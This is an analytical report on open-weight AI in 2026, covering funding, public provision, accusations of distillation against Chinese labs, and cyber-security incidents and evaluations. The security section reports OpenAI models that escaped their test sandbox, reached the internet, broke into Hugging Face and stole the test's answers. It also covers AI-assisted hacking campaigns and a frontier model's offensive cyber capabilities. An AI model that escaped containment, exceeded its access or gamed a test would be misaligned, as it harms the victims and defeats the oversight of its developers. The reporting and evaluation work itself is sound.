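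The size of Nvidia's spending on open models is uncertain. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that the company would spend $26 billion on them over five years, citing a regulatory filing and interviews that executives gave to Wired. But according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, the sum in the filings is what Nvidia has agreed to pay cloud companies for computing, and it covers research in general as well as a cloud service Nvidia sells. Only part of it can therefore be for open models. 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* that the total had reached about $27 billion by the end of January.

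A deal in August gives a clearer idea of how much Nvidia is willing to spend. The company invested $1 billion in Poolside, a start-up that trains models, and paid $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its training technology, according to 量子位's *英伟达400亿押注开源，边卖铲子边挖矿* (2026). Nvidia also hoped to hire Poolside's more than 100 engineers. The $7 billion is about 6% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia keeps roughly 75 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs, so a $3 billion training run would pay for itself if it led to $4 billion in extra sales, which is less than 1% of a year's revenue at that quarter's rate.

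In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert describes three ways this money could stop. Nvidia's models could become good enough to annoy its biggest customers, who sell closed ones. Competitors could take so much of its chip business that it could no longer afford to give models away. Or Nvidia could do so well that it decides to keep its best model for itself. So far, Nvidia has avoided a direct fight with its customers. 박 reports that Nvidia wants Nemotron 4, a family whose largest model should have about a trillion weights, to match the best open models, and is not trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia launched one member of the family, Nemotron 4 Super, at an event in Washington (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*).

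Another difficulty is that closed developers are among the main users of Nvidia's chips. If free models destroyed those developers' profits, Nvidia would have less to spend on free models, unless other buyers bought the chips instead.

Meta changed course twice in 2026. In April it kept Muse Spark closed. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as Meta's first model without open weights and notes that the company's enormous spending on data centres and researchers had to start paying for itself. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models distilled from Muse Spark (Nolan (2026), *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). It also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. On the day of the release, Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay urging Washington to remove hurdles for American open models instead of restricting foreign ones (Nolan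 (2026)).

Meta kept the promise on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for each token, and names several outside companies that sell access to it. But according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta had by then launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep closed.

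Meta is unlikely to stop releasing open models for lack of money, since it has one of the largest cash flows in the history of business, as Lambert noted on Interconnects. But it could stop if its interests change. When Zuckerberg made the case for Llama in 2024, Meta did not sell access to models. It now has its own API, and the more it earns from that, the more revenue it stands to lose by releasing a model for free.

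### Charging some of the users

A developer can also publish the weights and still charge large resellers, as Kimi K3's licence allows. Suppose, hypothetically, that resellers hand over 20% of their sales. The developer would recover a training cost of $300 million once resellers had sold $1.5 billion worth of answers. Recovering $3 billion would take $15 billion in sales, more than 40% of global spending on API access to models in 2025, by the estimate Nagle and Yue used. Licence fees could therefore pay for a cheap training run much more easily than an expensive one. The income would end if a rival published an equally good model under the MIT licence, since resellers would switch to it.

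A developer can also earn money before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did briefly with K3.1 Pro, and others could wait longer. If a model cost $3 billion to train and earns $400 million a month while nobody else can offer it, the developer recovers the whole cost in seven and a half months, and the public can then have the model for free. This only works if no other company publishes something as good in the meantime, so competition among open developers weakens it more than competition from closed ones.

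Before K3 came out, Lambert thought that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai looked precarious, and expected them to show signs of financial trouble in the coming years if they kept giving away their best models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists, that Chinese companies will be more tempted to close their models as the models get bigger. Lambert's prediction has not come true so far. Moonshot has since published two models, and Lambert wrote in July that Chinese laboratories had raised orders of magnitude less capital than American ones and used it more efficiently. But he expected the trouble to take years, so five months of success are weak evidence against his prediction.

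If these companies did run short of money, they would probably close their models and sell them. That would end the dominance of open weights, which Ball's argument assumes, and the government would not need to pay for anything.

### Pooled money and gifts

Lambert thinks that in the long run only a consortium can pay for open models near the frontier. Many companies want such models to exist but cannot spend billions of dollars on one. He expects them to be willing to pay a tenth of the cost each, or a fiftieth if enough join. For a $3 billion model, that is $300 million or $60 million each.

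The weakness is that a company can wait for the others to pay and then download the result. Suppose 50 companies would each gain $100 million from the model. If all join, each pays $60 million and is $40 million better off. If one leaves and the other 49 carry on, it pays nothing and is $100 million better off, while the others each pay about $61 million. The remaining members still come out ahead until only 30 are left, when each pays $100 million and gains nothing overall. Lambert's remedy is to give members something that outsiders cannot download, such as early access or a say in how large the models should be.

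He also admits that his first instinct is that a consortium would fail, because training a model takes close focus and a committee has to please everyone. Nvidia has started something similar with the Nemotron Coalition, whose eight members include Mistral and Perplexity. The members work together on data, model design and testing, but Lambert describes the coalition as one wealthy company's attempt to fund the idea.

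Ball and Lambert had discussed a consortium in March 2026, before Ball joined OpenAI. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Ball suggested that sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds could also contribute. He disliked the idea of a global consortium and called it "a socialist outcome", but added that it would be democratic socialism, not communism. In July he dropped that distinction. The distinction matters because a consortium with some public investors would give governments a share in the cost without putting any of them in charge of the service.

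Gifts already pay for some of the most open models, including Open Athena's, but the sums are much smaller. Lambert told Ball that Ai2, where he then worked, had budgets of around $100 million. Even if Ai2 spent $100 million on a single model, that would be a thirtieth of the $3 billion in these examples. Lambert also said that anyone starting a similar institute would mostly have to befriend a billionaire. Even then, the donor could lose interest at any time.

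Together, these sources could plausibly keep funding models some months behind the best. They would have more trouble funding frontier models, because developing new capabilities costs more than reproducing them. If open models ruined the leading companies, progress would slow. This is the strongest part of Ball's argument.

Even then, the state wouldn't necessarily have to step in. Weights that companies had already published would keep working, and training would keep getting cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given ability fell fourfold a year, which is Amodei's estimate of the usual trend, a model that costs $3 billion today would cost about $100 million in two and a half years, and a charity could afford it. The wait might be longer, because the trend depends on research that someone has to fund. A government might find any delay unacceptable, especially if a rival country was not waiting,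 but it would then be paying because of that rivalry rather than because private funding had ended.

### Computing power, weights and services

Governments can help with AI in several ways, most of which leave the market in place. They can subsidise computing power, as France did for BLOOM and the United States does through its National AI Research Resource pilot. They can pay for a model and publish the weights, which lets anyone run it, including companies that charge for access. They can also run a service themselves.

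If a government spends $3 billion training a model and then publishes it, its cost stays the same however many people use the model. If it also answers the public's questions for free, and each answer costs it a tenth of a cent, a trillion questions a year add $1 billion to its annual costs, and that amount grows as more people use the service. Finance ministries therefore have a strong reason to stop at publication and let companies run the model.

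*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing programmes into four types. Governments can contract private laboratories to supply models and computing, as India does. Universities and civic groups can build systems together, as in New York State's Empire AI. The state can keep close control over private companies, and the paper puts China in this group. Only the fourth type is direct public provision, and the paper's examples are GPT-SW3, a Swedish model for the Nordic languages, and ABCI in Japan.

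The American government has not come close to providing AI itself, even in Trump's AI Action Plan. Its programmes that give researchers computing power depend on annual budgets, so a new government can end them quickly.

### What China proposes

Ball wrote that state provision of AI as a public good is "precisely what China proposes". Chinese officials did call AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" in a plan for global AI governance they released in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, China's state planning agency wrote of "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South", as Johanna Costigan of DigiChina notes.

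Xi Jinping used similar words on the day Ball posted. In the official text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI". His examples were diplomatic, and none was an AI model: a United Nations resolution, two international initiatives, a plan to help other countries build their skills, and a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. He then promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, centres for AI applications run with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries.

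MAZU, which provides weather warnings, is the only AI service that China offers to supply in the speech. Governments in capitalist countries provide weather warnings too, so it is a poor example of communism. In discussing China's economy, Xi credited the "interplay between an efficient market and a well-functioning government" and said the country's core AI industries were worth at least a trillion yuan. He did not suggest anywhere in the speech that the state should take over from Moonshot or Alibaba.

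As far as these documents show, Ball was therefore right about the vocabulary but wrong about the proposal. Xi was speaking to foreign guests, and the Communist Party may have plans it doesn't announce, but Ball himself doubted in March that it had this plan. He told Lambert that to keep up with the United States, China would have to "fully socialize" its AI effort by pooling chips, data and researchers. The government would then have to be willing to give the results away, and he didn't think it would be. Lambert didn't expect it to happen either, because China's big technology companies would have to give up profitable businesses.

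The Chinese government may be more likely to restrict open models than to nationalise them. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions media reports that Beijing might limit foreign access to Chinese open models, but she thinks it is unclear whether the motive is safety or fear of losing technology.

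### The case for public AI

Some people openly argue for more public provision. Tan and colleagues note that weights do nothing until someone runs them. They compare open models to a library where the books are free, but which is so large that only people who can pay for a private guide can find and read them. They want governments to fund inference and further training as well as the first training run, and public institutions to host the models.

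Their other worry is that companies can stop publishing whenever they like. In May 2025 people downloaded one small Llama model about 6 million times a month, against 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and 29,000 for an Ai2 model of similar size. Most users of open models therefore relied on a company's goodwill. Meta's decision to close Muse Spark eleven months later shows that the worry was reasonable, although Meta reversed the decision within half a year and Chinese companies offered plenty of alternatives in the meantime.

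The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the big technology companies, also wants public money for computing and data, but is more concerned about who ends up with it. It wants governments to require open licences, public oversight and independent audits in return for funding, and to enforce competition law more strictly, because the subsidies could otherwise enrich large private laboratories. Tan and colleagues concede that cheaper inference at public expense would benefit Meta and other companies that build products on open models. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) proposes something closer to a shared laboratory. This research commons would have computing power on the scale of the frontier companies and bring together universities, industry and the public interest.

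A liberal can object that governments are bad at this kind of work. Officials move slowly, lobbyists influence them, and good engineers earn more elsewhere. Tan and colleagues call this a valid concern but point to successes such as GPS, the internet and CERN, the European physics laboratory. These examples show that public institutions can build difficult things, but they are less reassuring about speed. GPS satellites stay useful for many years, whereas the best open model of July 2026 had a successor by November.

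Ball raises a different liberal objection, about freedom. He told Lambert that people will depend on AI to speak and to run their lives, that some will use it to challenge those in power, and that governments will want to control it for good reasons and bad. A state that runs the main AI service could watch what people ask and cut them off. This is a serious argument against a public monopoly but a much weaker one against publicly funded weights, because anyone who distrusts the government's service can run the same model elsewhere. Ball made that point himself in March, when he called open weights "the insurance policy" against state power.

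As an alternative to subsidies, he hoped for a market in computing power like the one for electricity, where buyers can pay for what they need now or fix a price for later. That would help small developers without making officials choose among them. He acknowledged that it would not make a frontier training run cheap.

### Owners of computing power, or nationalised laboratories

Others expect power to end up with the largest technology companies rather than the state. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, whose work AI Now draws on, argue that open models do little by themselves to weaken those companies. Training and running models still takes scarce computing power, which the companies own. Tan and colleagues cite them for the warning that contributors to open projects may think they are building something shared while feeding "a pipeline that concentrates power".

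On this view, free weights would lead to private concentration among the cloud companies and chip makers that supply the computing power. Nvidia's profits and the hardware that K3 needs mostly fit this forecast.

Muse Spark Open is a partial exception. Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Each computer can read 1.2 terabytes a second. At one byte per weight, a single machine could read the model's 42 billion active weights about 29 times a second, which limits it to about 29 tokens a second for one user. That is fast enough for one person but far too slow for a company with thousands of customers, so individuals may be able to stop relying on cloud companies sooner than businesses can.

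The other forecast is that governments will take over closed laboratories. Ball and Lambert spoke the week the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with military contractors. Ball thought the designation would help open models in the long run, because American companies might start to share foreign governments' fear of being cut off.

Nationalising a closed laboratory makes more sense than nationalising an open one. A government that seizes a closed developer gets weights, staff and data centres that nobody else can use. Seizing Moonshot would not give a government exclusive use of K3, because the weights are already public, though it could still want the company's researchers and its next model. Governments that want AI for themselves therefore have a reason to take over closed laboratories, but funding open ones is a much cheaper way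 to provide AI to citizens.

Ball told Lambert that nationalising the frontier laboratories could be "one of the most tyrannical things" ever to happen in the United States. He did not expect the government to go that far, because he thought American institutions were too chaotic to follow through on their worst ideas.

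## Distillation and the charge of dumping in 2026

Dean Ball's argument assumed that someone who gives a model away still pays the full cost of training it. In 2026, American companies and officials complained that Chinese developers had avoided much of that cost by training on the outputs of American models.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers many questions, and a developer trains a weaker model (the student) to predict those answers token by token. The word once had a narrower meaning. In the method Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible output, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A company that buys answers through an API generally gets only the text, so it trains on the text.

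A student model can learn much more from a teacher model's written reasoning than from its final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment on a Llama model with about three billion weights, which at first solved under 1% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Training it on questions and final answers raised the score to 3.4%, while training it on reasoning written by GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%. The reasoning helped much less on a harder test, with scores of 12% to 16% compared with 11% for answers alone. Kimi K3 is nearly a thousand times larger than this student, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much K3 could have gained.

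Distillation takes relatively little compute because the student learns from a teacher's solutions instead of having to discover them. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it will need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to produce one success it can learn from in reinforcement learning. A teacher that solves the problem half the time will need an average of two. The developer can then reuse that solution in training as often as it likes.

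AI companies often distill their own models. Anthropic sells smaller, cheaper models and acknowledges that frontier laboratories routinely make such models by distilling larger ones. For its small Qwen3 models, Alibaba used a variant in which the small model attempts a problem and a larger Qwen model scores the attempt. Alibaba reported that this took about a tenth as much computing as reinforcement learning.

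### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce the worked solutions most useful for training another model. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It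 described this evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send, which helps explain why a company has trouble spotting distillation by checking accounts one at a time.

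The American government took up the complaint in April. In a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as writing that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

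The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data the company had obtained through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek had earlier denied that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. The agencies were more careful about the role of the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

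### The Chinese replies

China's government rejected the accusations and defended distillation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July, a spokesperson said the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reported that the day after the September advisory, the ministry again called the claims unfounded and threatened to retaliate if they were used to suppress Chinese companies.

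Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. This account comes from an American official quoted in a Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

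Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers openly describing distillation of American models. In 2024 a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers make a blanket denial hard to believe, but they do not show that anyone used fraudulent accounts or that K3 depended on the outputs of American models.

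The ministry's best argument was that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain them. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. That is too little time to pretrain a model of K3's size, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the final stages of training. But Moonshot could have started copying the older models on the agencies' list much earlier.

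### How much distillation explains

The American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered. Ball had doubted that distillation could explain K3, and Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects that distillation of closed American models had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

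They were partly answering different questions. Suppose a Chinese model would score 300 without distillation and scores 315 with it, while the best American model scores 320. Distillation accounts for less than 5% of the Chinese model's score but closes three-quarters of the gap. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital makes a similar distinction in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It credits Chinese laboratories with strong researchers and pretrained models, and argues that distillation helps them most with the expensive last stretch.

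The amount of data supports that view. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion, about a thousandth of what Open Athena is using to pretrain Marin 535B. At the July price of GPT-5.6 Sol, that much output would cost $510,000. K3 can't have got most of its general knowledge this way. Post-training needs far less data, though, and DeepSeek taught six small models to reason with about 800,000 examples. Anthropic's count also leaves out the last five months before K3 came out.

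Zvi Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3* and judged its post-training closer to the American frontier than its pretraining. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a shortage of chips, because pretraining a larger model takes so much computing power.

Catching up with a leading AI lab is also cheaper than leading, even without copying its models' outputs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest went on experiments. A competitor that learns from papers and products which ideas work can avoid many of the failed experiments, so some of the savings that officials attribute to distillation probably come from ordinary imitation.

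Dario Amodei takes a position between Lambert's and the government's. In a July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would otherwise allow, and can bring it within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that frontier outputs are an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but predicts that Chinese progress would not slow much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects their loss to cause a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

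The best way to settle the matter would be to post-train K3 twice from the same pretrained weights, once with the American outputs and once without. If the second version scored almost as well, Lambert would be right about K3. If it scored like a model from several months earlier, the official view would look much stronger. Only Moonshot can run this test, because it published K3's weights without the training data. If it doesn't, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish dated logs showing which skills Moonshot's accounts had asked about, and researchers could check whether K3 improved most in those skills.

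Even good logs would not show indirect copying. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that open models are now so strong that developers no longer need Claude or GPT as teachers. A student model could therefore learn from a Chinese model that had learned from Claude, without leaving any trace at Anthropic.

Another test is whether the lag grows after access is cut off. By November it had not grown. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale six weeks after the September advisory, and its lag at release was about a month shorter than K3's. This is only slight evidence against the official view, since Moonshot may have collected what it needed beforehand or found new accounts.

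### A free download and trade law

The complaint about copying soon became mixed up with one about price. Axios wrote that, if the allegations were true, Chinese companies had built comparable systems at lower cost and then "released subsidized versions into Western markets". This is close to the charge of dumping that American manufacturers have often made against Chinese steel and solar panels.

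In trade law, a company dumps a product when it exports the product for less than its normal value, usually the price at home. If there is no suitable home price, investigators can use the price in a third country, or the cost of production plus reasonable overheads and profit. The importing country may impose a duty only if the dumped imports cause or threaten material injury to its own producers. These rules, in Article VI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, apply to goods. Subsidies come under separate rules, so a subsidised product is not necessarily dumped.

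K3's weights pass the price test because they are free both in China and abroad. The dumping charge would be stronger against Moonshot's paid API if the company charged foreign customers less than Chinese ones, but these rules would not cover the API because it is a service.

The cost test is harder to apply because the training cost per copy depends on the number of copies. If training cost $300 million, the cost per download would be $3,000 with 100,000 downloads but $300 with a million, and anyone can copy a file they have already downloaded. The accusation of distillation also weakens this part of the case. The more Moonshot saved by learning from Claude, the smaller the difference between K3's production cost and a price of zero. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that DeepSeek's prices are low probably in part because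 of state subsidies, and also because distillation saves the company hundreds of millions of dollars or more in research.

Injury would also be hard to prove. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the quarter when K3 came out, and Amodei wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". An American business that uses K3 may pay an American host running Nvidia chips, in which case much of the money never goes to China. A percentage duty on the download would raise nothing because the download is free. American developers of open models could more plausibly claim to be losing users, but they give their weights away too. If a free download counted as dumping, other countries could accuse Meta of dumping Muse Spark Open.

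A looser version of the charge is more plausible. Lambert thinks China's economic planners want people to adopt Chinese AI first so that Chinese companies can profit later, as they did with cars and solar panels. Economists call it predatory pricing when a company sells below cost to drive out competitors and then raises its prices. Open weights make it harder to raise prices later because customers can keep using the old model. Customers would still need newer models eventually, and Sequoia warns that if China stopped publishing its best models, products built on the earlier ones would keep working but fall behind.

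### Who may learn from whom

Developers who object to distillation trained their own models on text that other people wrote. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the accusations were ironic because Anthropic had trained on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission. Authors, artists and media companies are suing AI developers over the same practice.

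Distillation differs from web scraping in that a customer who opens an API account agrees to its terms, whereas most people who published a web page never made an agreement with the company that copied it. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is also dishonest, whether or not the copying itself is wrong. But distillers generally pay for the tokens they collect, while most authors of web pages received nothing.

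American companies that obey these terms are at a disadvantage. According to Sequoia, the American start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its open-weight model Inkling independently but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training. It could legally do this with a Chinese open model but not with Claude or GPT. If Kimi learned from Claude, an American company obtained some of Claude's ability through a Chinese model. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese models.

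Ben Thompson of Stratechery proposes a law that would bar contract terms forbidding distillation, at least for American companies. The law would also declare the collection of training data to be fair use, so copyright holders could not prevent it. He argues that distillation is almost impossible to stop because it consists of asking a model questions, and that American open models would improve if their developers could learn directly from the best closed ones. He expects the frontier companies to do well anyway.

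His proposal could still reduce what developers earn from a new model. In the earlier example of a $3 billion model, if legal distillation shortened the developer's lead by two months, the developer would lose $600 million and might respond by charging more for access or keeping its best model to itself. Giving only American companies the right to distill would not keep the benefits in America, because anyone in China could download the open models those companies published.

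Sequoia suggests a compromise in which frontier companies sell training rights to approved Western and allied companies. Buyers would pay for what they used and submit to audits. They might get access only to older capabilities, and sellers could withhold the most sensitive biological and cyber skills. Thompson's proposed law, by contrast, does not guarantee the developers of teacher models any payment beyond the ordinary price of the tokens. It would instead protect them from copyright claims, at the expense of the writers and artists who are suing them.

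## Security: what the breaches and attacks of 2026 show

Supporters of open models accept that developers lose control of published weights, but many of them think openness makes people safer overall.

### The two claims

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia's open letter of 24 July 2026, opposes premature restrictions. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They also expect outsiders to find and fix more of a model's flaws if they can examine it. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and the signatories warn that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

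Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that it is very difficult to apply safeguards to open weights or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them once they are released. He rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it "at least as likely" that it would help attackers more, though he did not claim that openness always favours them. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years.

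Both sides want evidence, but the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for harm is reasonable when people can repair the damage, as they can after many computer break-ins, but it is a much worse rule if the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, the day Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend.

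Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with frontier models through commercial APIs. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the logs never left the company.

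Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well they could attack software, and had switched off the filters that normally stop dangerous hacking. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with programs from outside, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they broke in and took the answers.

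The investigation supports the letter's claim about defenders, since an open model worked when closed ones did not. But Hugging Face, which signed the letter, said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later added the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Closed developers could therefore solve much of this problem by vetting defenders before an emergency. A company that has not applied or was turned down would still need its own model and the machines to run it.

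The breach is evidence that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. OpenAI had kept the weights private, but the models still attacked another company. In its later technical report, OpenAI concluded that its product guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That is a good argument for such guardrails, but only the developer decides when they are on. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

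Outsiders also misuse the closed models that companies sell. ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security staff, describes a Chinese-backed group that had Claude carry out 80–90% of each operation. People stepped in at only four to six points.

### The attacks of the autumn

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of hacking frameworks (programs that let a language model carry out an attack step by step) "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to closed models.

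Artex was the framework that worried officials most. A Chinese security engineer released it in August, and it works with any language model. The FBI warned that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, 2026). In one campaign, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI alert (Hays Post, *FBI warning*, 2026). Officials have also tied Artex to breaches at the CIA and the FBI (Constantin, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, 2026).

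The engineer removed Artex from GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version continued to spread, as copies of published weights would.

The autumn attacks are weaker evidence about open weights than they first appear, because the NCSC mentioned open models and resold access together without estimating how many attackers used each. If most attackers used resold access to Claude or GPT, keeping every model closed would have changed little. Even those who used open models could have switched to a reseller, so the marginal risk from open models is smaller than a count of the attacks involving them would imply. Investigators could reduce this uncertainty by reporting which model was used in each intrusion, when they can tell.

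Open models make repeated attacks much cheaper. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make 11 attempts with Claude or 840 with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model is weaker, but many victims are easy targets. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

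David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacker can tolerate an agent that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital cannot let an agent reconfigure its network if one mistake might shut the network down.

### Tests of Kimi K3 and other open models

In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that open models had already narrowed the gap with Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model, enough to make the dispute over access to it pointless. A joint test of K3 the next month by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggested otherwise. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they asked K3 to write exploits, programs that use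 a flaw to break in, for 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average.

The institutes also ran K3 on the simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to establish K3's success rate, but if it is one in ten, someone who used K3 to attack 22 similar networks would have a 90% chance of completing the attack on at least one. Real companies may be harder targets, because the simulation had no active defenders and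 no penalty for setting off alarms.

K3 did better on shorter problems. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which tested a copy on the evaluators' own machines, found that K3 was strong at bounded tasks such as forging certificates and exploiting browsers, and especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

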